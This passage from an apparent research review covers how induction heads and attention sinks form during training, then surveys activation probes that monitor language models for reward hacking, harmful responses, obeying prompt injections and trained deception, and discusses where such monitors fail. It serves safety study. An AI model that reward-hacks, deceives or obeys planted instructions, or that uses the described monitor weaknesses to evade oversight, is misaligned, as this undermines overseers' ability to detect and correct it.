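W_out = (η / N) Σ_k u_k (E[x | answer = k] − E[x])ᵀ

Here η is the step size, N is the number of characters in the vocabulary, u_k is the unembedding vector for character k, and x is the average that the head passes on. E[x] is the mean of x over all sequences, and E[x | answer = k] is its mean over sequences whose answer is k. The difference between these means mainly contains character k, with a weight of about 1/T for a sequence of length T. Over many sequences, this small difference is enough to link each character to its own logit. The model doesn't yet predict well, because every character in the sequence gets a higher logit.

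Once the output matrix has these links, attending to the partner's position raises the right logit, so training can make the upper attention matrix favour that position. The upper head can recognise the position because the untrained lower head averages all the characters up to each position. After the trigger first appears, every later average includes a small contribution from it.

Suppose the sequence has 100 characters, with the trigger at positions 49 and 100 and its partner at position 50. At position 50, the trigger makes up 2% of the average because it is one of 50 characters. The averages at positions 1 to 48 don't include the trigger, and those after position 50 dilute it with more characters. Across the whole sequence, the trigger's mean contribution is about 0.7%. The trigger's trace is therefore stronger than average at position 50, where the answer is, and the upper attention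 matrix can learn to match the current character with that trace.

**The lower attention matrix.** The upper head now attends to every position with a trace of the trigger, so its predictions are still close to chance. They would improve if the lower head put a stronger trace at the partner's position, which it can do by attending to the character just before. After one training step, the link from position t to position t − 1 has a strength roughly proportional to

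a × b × P(t − 1) / t

The number a is the strength of the links in the output matrix, b is the strength of the links in the upper attention matrix, and P(t − 1) is the probability that the trigger first appears at position t − 1. If either a or b is zero, the product is zero, so the lower head gets no signal in this calculation until both upper matrices have learned something.

The formula also predicts weaker learning at later positions, and in the experiments the lower head learned the first 64 positions much faster than the rest. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, trace this weakness to how the model encodes positions. When they encoded the distance between two characters instead of their absolute positions, the lower head attended to the preceding character equally strongly throughout the sequence. They trained the matrices in the same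 order as Bietti and colleagues, so the result doesn't test that order independently.

### What the simplified model leaves out

The calculation trains one matrix at a time, starting from the top. It proves that training in this order can build the circuit, but not that a model will learn in this order when everything trains at once. The experiments with joint training support only part of the order, mainly that the global bigrams and the output matrix are learned early.

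In the simplified model, Bietti and colleagues also froze the vectors for characters and positions, the unembedding, and the matrices that determine what the lower head copies. A random matrix preserves enough information for the upper head to recognise what the lower head copied, so the lower head had to learn only where to attend. They also trained a version with a standard feed-forward block, normalisation and no frozen parts, and its learning curves were similar. When they used four heads per layer, one lower head did most of the attending to the previous token, but several upper heads shared the induction task, which made it harder to tell what each one had learned.

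The artificial text may matter more than the frozen matrices. Under the global bigrams, the next character depends only on the current one, so the character before that is useful only for induction. In real text, the word before the current one often helps predict the next one directly. For example, "City" is much more likely after "New York" than after "York" alone.

### Later work on the top-down order

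Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved the same order for three parts that train together. Their model sees N pairs of an item and a label, then has to give the label for one of the items. They showed that their simplified two-layer transformer can change in only 19 independent ways during training, however large it is. In experiments, only three of the corresponding numbers grew large:

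- α makes the lower head attend from each label to its item.
- β makes the upper head attend from the final item to the matching label.
- γ makes the model output whatever label the upper head retrieves.

All three start at zero, and Muşat and colleagues count a part as emerged when its number reaches 1/2. The parts always emerge in the order γ, β, α. At the start, γ has a gradient of about 1/N, because the average of all the items and labels already contains the right label. The gradients of β and α are at most about 1/N². For long lists, doubling the number of pairs therefore roughly doubles the time until γ emerges and quadruples the time until β and α do.

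The proof assumes that only these three numbers can change, that all the input vectors are at right angles to each other, and that the question is always about the last pair. In an experiment where all 19 numbers could change, these three grew in much the same way. This experiment supports the order more strongly than the step-by-step calculation does, though the model has only two layers and uses artificial data.

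Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, explain why attention should lag behind the output layer even in a model with one attention layer. Their main task is to decide whether a string contains a particular symbol. The model's prediction is

prediction = Σ β_i γ_i − 1

Here γ_i is the share of attention on symbol i, and β_i is the output weight for that symbol. (These are not the β and γ of Muşat and colleagues.) The attention shares add up to 1, so if every β_i equals the same number b, the prediction is b − 1 wherever the model attends, and training does not change the attention. The output weights have to differ before attention can learn which symbol matters.

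Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that one training step on attention followed by any amount of training on the output layer fails for at least one target symbol. Training the output layer, then attention, then the output layer again works for every symbol. They also tested a simpler version of Bietti and colleagues' task, with a finished previous-token head built in:

| Training | Accuracy on new examples |
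|---|---|
| Attention only | 2% |
| Output layer only | 16% |
| One step on attention, then the output layer | 26% |
| One step on the output layer, then one on attention | 100% |
| Both together | 100% |

This supports the order in which the output and attention matrices learn in the upper layer. It can't show whether the upper or the lower head learns first, because the lower one is already in place. One task, in which the string had to contain two particular symbols, was an exception. Training attention alone reached 94% accuracy on it, about the same as the three-step method at 93%, while training everything together reached 99%. The model had four heads with random output weights, and some of these may have favoured the right symbols by chance. Large language models have many more heads, so their output layer may not always need to learn first.

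*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) provides less direct support. The researchers trained small two-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters from two labelled examples. With five possible labels, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy first levelled off at about 50%, because the models had learned to choose one of the two labels in the prompt but not to match the images. It then rose abruptly to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

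One would expect the 50% plateau if the output matrix learned to copy before the attention heads learned which tokens to attend to. However, Singh and colleagues found that the lower layer's heads contributed directly to the predictions early in training, so the plateau may not come from the upper layer alone.

They also fixed parts of the computation at their ideal values throughout training, a method they call *clamping*. They used it to separate the circuit into three parts: the lower layer, the upper head's matching, and the copying of the label to the output. Each part learned fairly smoothly when the other two were clamped. With only the lower layer clamped, learning was still abrupt, but the jump took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The lower layer's slow development therefore can't be the only reason for the jump. Clamping doesn't show which part comes first in normal training,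 and the timing also depends on the data. More types of image delayed matching, and more labels delayed copying.

A lower layer can sometimes get a useful signal early. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) studies sequences in which each token depends on an earlier one. The same positions are linked in every sequence, but the rules linking them change. The paper proves that the first attention layer's gradient measures how much information each token gives about the others, so training finds which positions are linked. In one special case, the result is an induction head. Muşat and colleagues describe this training as staged, so the proof doesn't establish the order in which layers learn in ordinary training. But it does show that a lower layer's signal depends on the task and training procedure as well as the layer's position.

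### Attention sinks start above the lowest layers

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) measures which heads act as attention sinks in models trained on real text. These heads attend mostly to the first token, regardless of the text. The study covers up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, all with 16 layers numbered from 0. A head counts as a sink if it gives the first token at least 30 times as much attention as a baseline position.

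No head in layers 0 and 1 was a sink at any checkpoint. In Pythia 1B, the first sinks appeared in layers 6 to 8 and 10 to 14, and layers 2 and 3 never had any. OLMoE already had sinks in layers 7 to 10, 12 and 13 at its first public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, but had none in layer 2 until about 2.5 trillion tokens.

For OLMo 1B, Xu dates the first sink in layer 4 to 10 billion tokens and the first in layer 2 to 264 billion, about 26 times later. But the study's counts show no sinks anywhere in the model at 52 billion tokens, even though Xu reports that heads never stop being sinks. They show 9 sinks in layer 4 at 117 billion tokens, when layer 2 still had none, and 11 in layer 2 at 264 billion. Layer 4 therefore developed sinks first, but the gap may be closer to a factor of 2 than 26.

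"Middle layers first" also only loosely describes OLMo 1B, whose earliest counted sinks were in layers 3 to 5. The more consistent result is that sinks formed later, or not at all, in the layers just above the bottom two. Xu suggests that a sink is useful only after earlier layers have combined information from several tokens. This could explain why layers 0 and 1 have no sinks, but not why layer 2 would get them so much later than layer 4.

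### Induction comes before most sinks

Xu also compared when induction heads and sinks appear. The table gives the first checkpoint, in billions of tokens, at which each model reached a milestone.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| At least 10% of heads are sinks | 6 | 264 | 41 |
| At least 50% of heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |

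Xu concludes that induction forms 10 to 20 times earlier than sinks in OLMo 1B and OLMoE, two models trained on a web-text collection called DCLM. But Xu dates induction from the first three induction heads and sinks from the point at which half of all heads are sinks, a much stricter threshold. OLMo 1B had 19 sinks by 117 billion tokens, so comparing the first few heads of each kind would give a gap of about five times. In OLMoE, 3.5% of heads were already sinks at the checkpoint where induction first appeared, so we can't tell which began first.

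There is therefore good evidence that induction heads form before sinks become widespread, but OLMo 1B is the only model where they clearly form before the first sinks. By the end of training, every layer with an induction head also had at least one sink, so the two kinds of head can share a layer even when they formed at very different times.

### The first induction heads are often replaced

The heads that perform induction also change during training. Xu compared the induction heads present when the circuit first formed with those in the finished model. Their Jaccard similarity was 0.33 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and 0.29 in OLMoE, which means that about a third of the heads that appeared in either set appeared in both. The figures depend on the cut-off for counting a head as an induction head, but they stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 at every cut-off Xu tried.

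In OLMo 1B, new induction heads formed and none were lost. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads lost the pattern almost completely. For one of them, the ratio of attention on the induction position to attention on a baseline position fell from 165 to 3. Over the same period, the ratio for a head in layer 9 rose from 25 to 165.

Xu tested whether heads that no longer look like induction heads still contribute to induction, by zeroing groups of heads and measuring accuracy on artificial repeated sequences. In Pythia 1B, three early induction heads later became attention sinks. Zeroing them lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but made almost no difference at the end of training.

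One of the early heads in OLMoE became a duplicate-token head. Removing it from the finished model still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large drop when total accuracy was only about 4–5%. Removing another head, which had detected duplicates throughout training and never looked like an induction head, lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. Searching only for the induction pattern can therefore miss heads that the circuit depends on.

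Tigges and colleagues had already found in Pythia that a computation can persist while the heads that perform it change. Xu used ablations to show that a head can also stop following the induction pattern and still be part of the circuit. Each model comes from a single training run, so different heads might be replaced in another run.

### Why both orders can be right

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) seems to contradict the top-down result. The language model in that study first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common longer phrases. It then formed previous-token heads, followed by induction heads, so the lower half of the induction circuit came first, as Kendiukhov also states in a review.

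These studies don't put the same things in order, however:

| What is ordered | Example | Order found |
|---|---|---|
| Weight matrices | Bietti and colleagues | Upper output, upper attention, lower attention |
| Heads, identified by what they do | *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* | Previous-token heads, then induction heads |
| Readable information | Parley, with fixed trees | Layer 1, then 2, then 3 |
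| Behaviour | Bietti and colleagues | Common pairs, then partners from the context |

Even in a circuit that forms from the top down, the upper head may be the last to show its final attention pattern. Researchers usually identify an induction head by where it attends. In Bietti and colleagues' calculation, the upper head's weights are nearly ready before the lower head has learned anything. But until the lower head works, the upper head attends to every position that carries some information about the trigger, and cannot single out the right one. A study that dates heads by their attention patterns could therefore find that the lower head, which is the previous-token head, formed first, or that both formed at once, even though the upper head's weights formed earlier.

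The circuits may also differ in whether the lower part is useful on its own. It was in the artificial grammars that models learned from the bottom up, but not in Bietti and colleagues' text. Real text probably falls somewhere in between. One test would be to repeat Bietti and colleagues' experiment with artificial text in which the next character depends on the previous two. If being useful on its own explains the order, the lower head should start learning much earlier than in the original experiment.

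Sinks need a different explanation because, unlike induction heads, they don't depend on a second head. They show that a computation can form later in a lower layer than in a higher one, as does the symbol that Parley found forming last but in the middle layers. Neither result shows when the lower layer learned its other functions.

Evidence from public checkpoints doesn't yet show which half of the induction circuit forms first in large models. In OLMo 1B, Xu found three induction heads at 23 billion tokens but didn't find 30 previous-token heads until 117 billion. This doesn't show that induction came first, because a few previous-token heads would have been enough to support it. A more direct test would be to put a finished previous-token head into earlier checkpoints and measure induction. If induction then worked well in a checkpoint that hadn't yet formed its own previous-token heads,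 the upper-layer weights must have been ready first.

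## Catching an undesired capability before the output

A middle layer of a trained model may hold an answer or a plan before the model outputs it, and may also hold information that the model never outputs. Researchers try to use this in two ways, which need different tests.

A *monitor* reads activations while the model generates text and raises an alarm if harmful output seems likely. It is useful only if it predicts this better than a classifier reading the same text. An *audit* looks for knowledge or abilities that the model's behaviour doesn't reveal, so it has to recover information that isn't already in the model's answers or output probabilities.

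### Layers ahead and tokens ahead

Suppose a model with 32 layers takes 20 milliseconds to produce each token. A probe on layer 16 can be read about 10 milliseconds before the token is ready, which is enough time for software to block that token but not for much else. If the harmful part of the response is still 200 tokens away, the probe gives about four seconds of warning, and a probe on the last layer gives only about 10 milliseconds less.

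Most of the useful warning time therefore comes from text the model hasn't written yet. The choice of layer matters mainly because the sign may be clearer in some layers than in others. Csordás and colleagues found that most layers in the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B have almost no effect on later tokens, so a plan that guides later text should be readable by about the middle layer of such a model.

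### Reward hacking during generation

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor for it in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B. They fine-tuned several versions of each model, varying the share of training examples that contained reward hacking from 0% to 100%.

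At every generated token, the monitor passes the residual stream from each of the last four layers through a sparse autoencoder. A linear classifier then estimates the probability of reward hacking. The monitor averages these estimates over tokens and layers, and flags the response if the average reaches 0.5. The classifiers were trained only on the 0% and 100% versions, so the mixed versions tested whether they generalise.

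Wilhelm and colleagues compared the flags with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For versions trained on any reward hacking, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. During step-by-step reasoning, the estimated probability of reward hacking started high and then declined in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen. Falcon resembled Qwen when 5% or 10% of its training examples were reward hacking, and its curve was flatter when the share was higher. A monitor that stopped reading after the first 64 tokens would therefore work better on Llama than on Qwen.

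These results are weaker evidence for early warning than they seem. The F1 scores come from averages over whole answers, so they don't measure how reliable an alarm would be partway through an answer. A monitor can also get a high F1 by flagging everything. If nine in ten of a model's answers were reward hacking, a monitor that flagged them all would score 0.95.

The classifiers also learned to tell which of two fine-tuned models had produced the activations. Both models answered the same prompts, which rules out topic as an explanation, but their answers may have differed in style or vocabulary. Wilhelm and colleagues didn't test whether a classifier trained on the text could do as well.

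### Forecasting harm from the first token

In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a whole response would be harmful from the activations just after its first token. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B answer prompts from five safety benchmarks, and three other language models judged the complete responses. They kept only the responses on which all three judges agreed, which excluded the hardest cases.

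For each layer, the method trains a linear classifier, keeps the activation dimensions with the largest weights, and averages dimensions that behave alike. A small neural network then combines the layers. On Llama, F1 ranged from 64 to 79 out of 100 across the five benchmarks. The average was 73, compared with 61 for a probe on the last layer alone and 60 for the best single layer. The signal therefore seems to be spread over several layers, so a single onset layer would describe it poorly.

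A text classifier trained on the first ten generated tokens scored only 38 to 56 on Llama, but it was not given the prompt, whereas the activations after the first token reflect the entire prompt. A fairer comparison would train the classifier on the prompt as well. The prompt seems to influence the method's predictions, since Wang and colleagues report false alarms when a dangerous-sounding prompt led to a safe response. When they trained the method on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its average F1 on Llama fell to between 42 and 59.

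The Qwen results on the HarmEval benchmark show that F1 scores can be unreliable when harmful responses are rare. The judges agreed that 458 responses were safe and 9 were harmful. On the test portion, the text classifier and ForeSight had the same accuracy, 98.94%, but F1 scores of 49.73 and 83.06. If F1 is the average of separate scores for harmful and safe responses, these figures exactly match a test set of 94 responses with one harmful one. The text classifier would have called everything safe, and ForeSight would have caught the harmful response and raised one false alarm. The 33-point gap therefore probably comes from a single harmful response.

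Wang and colleagues also tried to act on the forecast. They took 25 prompts that Llama had answered harmfully and drew new first tokens until the predicted risk was low. This worked for 21 prompts, and 17 of the final responses were safe. They call this a preliminary check, and they did not compare it with drawing new first tokens at random.

### Detecting an attack is not predicting the response

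An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may come across instructions planted by an attacker, which is called prompt injection. The agent may obey or ignore them. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, tested whether probes can tell these outcomes apart before the agent acts. In the main experiment, a probe on layer 20 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B learned to separate cases that ended in an unsafe action from all other cases, with or without an attack.

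| What happened | Cases | Flagged before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, then an unsafe action | 141 | 141 |
| Attack, but no unsafe action | 99 | 99 |
| No attack | 40 | 18 |

The probe caught every unsafe action in advance, but it also flagged every attack that the agent resisted. Sinha evaluated the probe by its *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probe's AUROC was 1.000 for separating attacked cases from clean ones, but only 0.672 for predicting which attacked cases would end in an unsafe action.

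When Sinha trained only on attacked cases, the same kind of probe improved to 0.763, and a logistic probe reached 0.853. But a classifier based on word counts in the visible text reached 0.855. Similar experiments on Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B also gave useful predictions before the action. When no group of related tasks was split between training and testing, the probe beat the text classifier on Mistral (0.856 to 0.806) and tied with it on OLMo (both 0.905). Activations may still be useful when the monitor can't see the full text.

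Sinha also describes a more complete failure, reported by Fomin, David and LeVi. Their probe separated two sets of constructed examples perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but fired on none of 143 audited contexts and none of 342 further cases in which the model went on to act unsafely. Sinha suggests that the training contrast could explain such failures, but didn't rerun their data. A perfect score on constructed examples doesn't show that a probe can predict actions.

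### A truth probe that follows the wrong label

A probe can also fail because two labels are identical in its training data. In an experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
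| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals. On the ally rows, the true bit always matches the answer to give, so a probe trained only on those rows can't learn to distinguish the two. On the rival rows, they are opposites. In the last layer, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 as a detector of the true bit, while a probe trained on both kinds of row scored 1.000 on the same activations.

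In a depth profile, a probe's failure at some layer is poor evidence that the information is missing there. The ally-trained probe began to fail partway up the network, but the probe trained on both kinds of row reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there, so the bit was still recoverable. The result supports no broader conclusion, because the second probe had about twice as many training examples and may simply have read a copy of the bit from the prompt.

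Refitting a probe for each condition can mislead too. For one wording of the instructions to Llama 3.1 8B, a newly fitted probe scored 0.080 on the rival rows, while a probe carried over from another wording scored 0.986. Both probes scored perfectly on new ally examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes a related problem in earlier work, where truth probes failed on statements containing a negation.

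### Do activations hold more than the output?

In an audit, a probe matters mainly for what it adds to the model's own output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3 models whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from given premises. The smallest model answered YES every time, but a probe on layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

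Most of that information had reached the output. The researchers subtracted the logit of NO from the logit of YES to get a margin. Suppose valid conclusions have margins around 4 and invalid ones around 2. Both are above zero, so the model always answers YES, but a cut-off of 3 would separate them. In the real model, fitting a single cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy of written answers | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
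|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

In the two larger models, the probe added only about 0.01. The largest model's written answers were less accurate partly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Internal access helped more on a task about following short paths on a grid, where the smallest model's probe scored 0.704 and its margin scored 0.587.

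In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) seem to find a much larger gap. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they averaged the difference between activations for right and wrong answers over 50 questions. The resulting direction worked best 56–70% of the way through the models' layers. On ARC, a set of science questions, using this direction to choose answers gave the right one 45–80% of the time, compared with 35–48% for ranking answers by the probability of their wording.

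That ranking is a weak measure of what a model would say, because it scores each answer without showing the model the other options. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) cites evidence that the gap between internal states and output is near zero on ARC and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The direction also failed to help when a model wrote its own answers to trivia questions. Using it to choose among five answers gave 35.3% accuracy, against 36.0% for the model's default answer, though Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the change in answer format. TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, may be a real exception, because a direction fitted to that test scored 72–81%, compared with 29–40% for the probability ranking.

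Other studies do find that probes outperform the model's own answers. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 94% of the time about which capabilities a query required, while the model was right 68% of the time when asked directly with four examples. *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) estimated figures such as county unemployment more accurately from activations than from the models' written answers. In both studies, part of the probes' advantage may come from the labelled data used to train them, which can teach them the right categories or scale.

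### What a probe may be reading instead

Even a probe that beats the model's own answers may be tracking something other than the intended property. Researchers can test for the most common alternatives:

- **Topic.** A probe for unsafe prompts may react to alarming words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 0–3% of ordinary instructions but 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. They did beat text-only classifiers, with AUROCs of 0.878–0.931 against 0.728, so they weren't reading vocabulary alone.
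- **Format.** When Qwen3 models wrote out conclusions themselves, many errors were fragments or half-finished sentences. Ten visible features, including length and format, predicted correctness in the 4-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.947, ahead of 0.818 for probes, as Villuri and colleagues found.
- **Difficulty.** Some questions are hard for every model. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), probes predicted a model's errors with AUROCs of 0.58–0.72, while the failures of five other models on the same questions predicted them with 0.86–0.93.
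- **Recall.** A model may retrieve a false association in much the same way as a fact. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, found that the activations for one type of false answer largely overlap with those for true answers, so standard detectors miss them.

A probe's advantage over a text classifier also depends on how strong the classifier is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that runs its layers repeatedly. Among responses that hadn't stated an answer within 48 tokens, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the text. But a language model fine-tuned to read the text predicted correctness better than those simple features, and across questions the probe didn't beat every such model.

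### When the behaviour is rare

Suppose an invented monitor catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.98. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, also depends on how common harm is:

precision = r s / (r s + (1 − r) f)

Here r is the share of responses that are harmful, s is the share of harmful responses that the monitor catches, and f is the share of safe responses that it flags. The table shows the same monitor applied to 100,000 responses.

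| Harmful responses | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (50%) | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

In the last row, more than 98% of alarms are false. The monitor is right 95% of the time, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

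Such a monitor could still help reviewers choose which responses to check more carefully. They would read 5,085 responses instead of 100,000 and find 90 of the 100 harmful ones. Blocking every flagged response would be much harder to justify, because 4,995 of them are harmless.

The false-alarm rate also depends on who uses the model. If a probe flags 1% of ordinary requests and 35% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the overall rate is 4.4% when a tenth of safe requests sound dangerous and 18% when half do. A security company might have far more false alarms than the benchmark suggested.

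Checking every token creates more chances for a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token and independent errors, a safe response of 500 tokens would trigger at least one alarm 39% of the time. Errors on neighbouring tokens aren't independent in practice, but longer responses still have more chances to trigger a false alarm. Averaging over many tokens, as Wilhelm and colleagues do, reduces this problem but delays the warning.

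### What an early onset layer means for safety

An auditor can use the onset layer to decide where to start reading and to estimate how early in a forward pass a warning could come. In Villuri and colleagues' smallest model, probes scored at most 0.60 through layer 4 and levelled off around 0.95 by layer 16, so a monitor on the first few layers would have been nearly useless. The best layer to monitor also depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. Armstrong and colleagues' correctness directions worked best somewhat above the middle layers, while the probes for a model's own errors in *Knowing Without Naming* worked best in late layers, at 76–80 of 80 in the largest models.

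Training a model further can change how a probe performs on it, even if the probe still reads the same layer. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, researchers applied the original probes to models trained further on another model's outputs, and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the probes flagged rose to 38–68%. An auditor therefore has to retest a probe on each new version of a model.

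You can't tell from the onset layer when in training the capability arose. In Parley's artificial grammar, for example, the symbol that formed last in training was already readable by the middle layer.

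## Catching an undesired capability before it shows in training

A monitor that reads activations can warn about a single response. A developer who examines the model during training might get a warning thousands of steps before any version of the model shows an undesired capability. This requires a *precursor*, an internal change that comes before the behaviour it is meant to predict. A useful precursor must also be absent when the behaviour won't appear, and few studies have checked for that.

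### A circuit that grew before the test score

The best-known example comes from *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of all possible pairs and soon memorised them. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples, then rose to nearly 100%.

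Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, adds the angles, and scores each possible answer c roughly as

score(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Here a and b are the two numbers, each k is a frequency, and α_k is its weight. When a = 100, b = 20 and c = 7, the bracket equals 113, so every cosine is 1 and the score is at its maximum. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

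They used this to build two *progress measures*, quantities that track a circuit as it forms. Restricted loss is the prediction error when only the five frequencies contribute to the logits. Excluded loss is the error on the training examples when those five are removed. Removing them has little effect on this error if the network has only memorised the examples.

| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
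|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall, while test loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly as the network sheds what it memorised |

The circuit therefore grew for about 8,000 epochs before it showed in the test score. But both measures need the list of five frequencies, which came from the finished network, so someone watching the run at epoch 5,000 would not have had it. Nanda and colleagues also say that they can't predict when the jump will come.

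Language models sometimes show a similar lag between a change inside the model and a change in its performance. Barez and colleagues describe one study in which attention to grammatical relations emerged before scores on a grammar test improved, and another in which circuits for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge was not improving. They caution that no one has shown that numerical results from grokking carry over to large-scale pre-training.

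### Signals that don't need a known circuit

Some measures can be applied without knowing how the network solves the task. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much the order of two training steps matters. From the same weights, the network takes a step on batch A and then one on batch B, and separately does B first:

defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ × ‖η g_B‖)

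θ_AB and θ_BA are the resulting weights, g_A and g_B are the gradients, and η is the step size. The defect is zero if the order makes no difference.

Xu trained small transformers either to turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions or to track how deeply brackets are nested. Among the runs that grokked, the defect rose before grokking in 11 of 12 command runs and all 15 bracket runs. Changes to training that increased the defect also made grokking come sooner, which suggests that the defect is more than a side effect. Xu took the rule for detecting a rise from earlier work and did not tune it to these runs.

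The formula for the amount of warning, however, was fitted afterwards. For the command task it is

lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

For a run that groks at step 115,000, like the slowest in that set, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the warning before training began. The formula describes past runs and can't be used as a general forecast.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes a method closer to forecasting, in which a short pilot run sets the threshold for a new task before the main run starts. This could work because the critical value of the paper's internal measure varied by less than 3% between runs.

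### Representations that collapse and recover

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) looked for a signal that also works in language models. Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing, comparing, sorting, parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of ones), addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty. A model counted as having acquired a task once its accuracy reached 50% and stayed at or above that level for three checkpoints in a row.

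The main measure, *RankMe*, estimates how many independent directions a set of activations uses. Billa collected the final layer's activations for 200 examples of a task and computed their singular values σ_i, which give the strength of each direction:

p_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j

RankMe = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

Four equally strong directions give a RankMe of 4. If one direction has 97% of the total strength and the other three have 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2.

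RankMe fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps for every task at every model size, then recovered. For modular arithmetic, it fell to about 2 at every size. This fits Nanda and colleagues' result, since a circle spans two dimensions.

The models acquired the first five tasks early, mostly within 2,500 steps, during or soon after the collapse. Addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, the three hard tasks, usually took thousands of steps or more. In all 54 combinations of hard task, model size and random seed at the middle level of difficulty, RankMe reached its low point before the model acquired the task.

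Billa then measured RankMe in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. RankMe fell by 50–90% within the first 256 steps, then partly recovered. On seven standard benchmarks, there was no delay between this change and the behaviour, which Billa attributes to the benchmarks being easy for the larger models.

To find a harder task, Billa screened seven more benchmarks and chose logical deduction, in which the model works out an order from several clues. Pythia-2.8B scored 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. RankMe on these prompts was lowest at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000, about 49,000 steps before the ability appeared.

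Linear probes on the final layer also found answers that the models couldn't yet give. The table shows results at the middle level of difficulty for the smallest model, at the last checkpoint before it acquired each task.

| Task | Model's accuracy on whole answers | Probe's accuracy on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0% | 81% |
| Reversing | 2% | 83% |
| Addition | 43% | 75% |
| Modular arithmetic | 46% | 79% |
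| Multiplication | 44% | 76% |

As Billa notes, the two columns measure different things. The probe is scored on each token, while the model is scored on the whole answer. A copied answer has five tokens, so a probe that is right 81% of the time on each one would get the whole answer right 35% of the time if its errors are independent. That is still far above the model's 0%. For addition, where answers have two or three digits, the same calculation gives 42–56%, so the probe's advantage over the model may be small or absent. Probes also did well on some tasks when the model's weights were still random, because a trained classifier can learn part of the task itself.

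### Does the collapse show which capability is coming?

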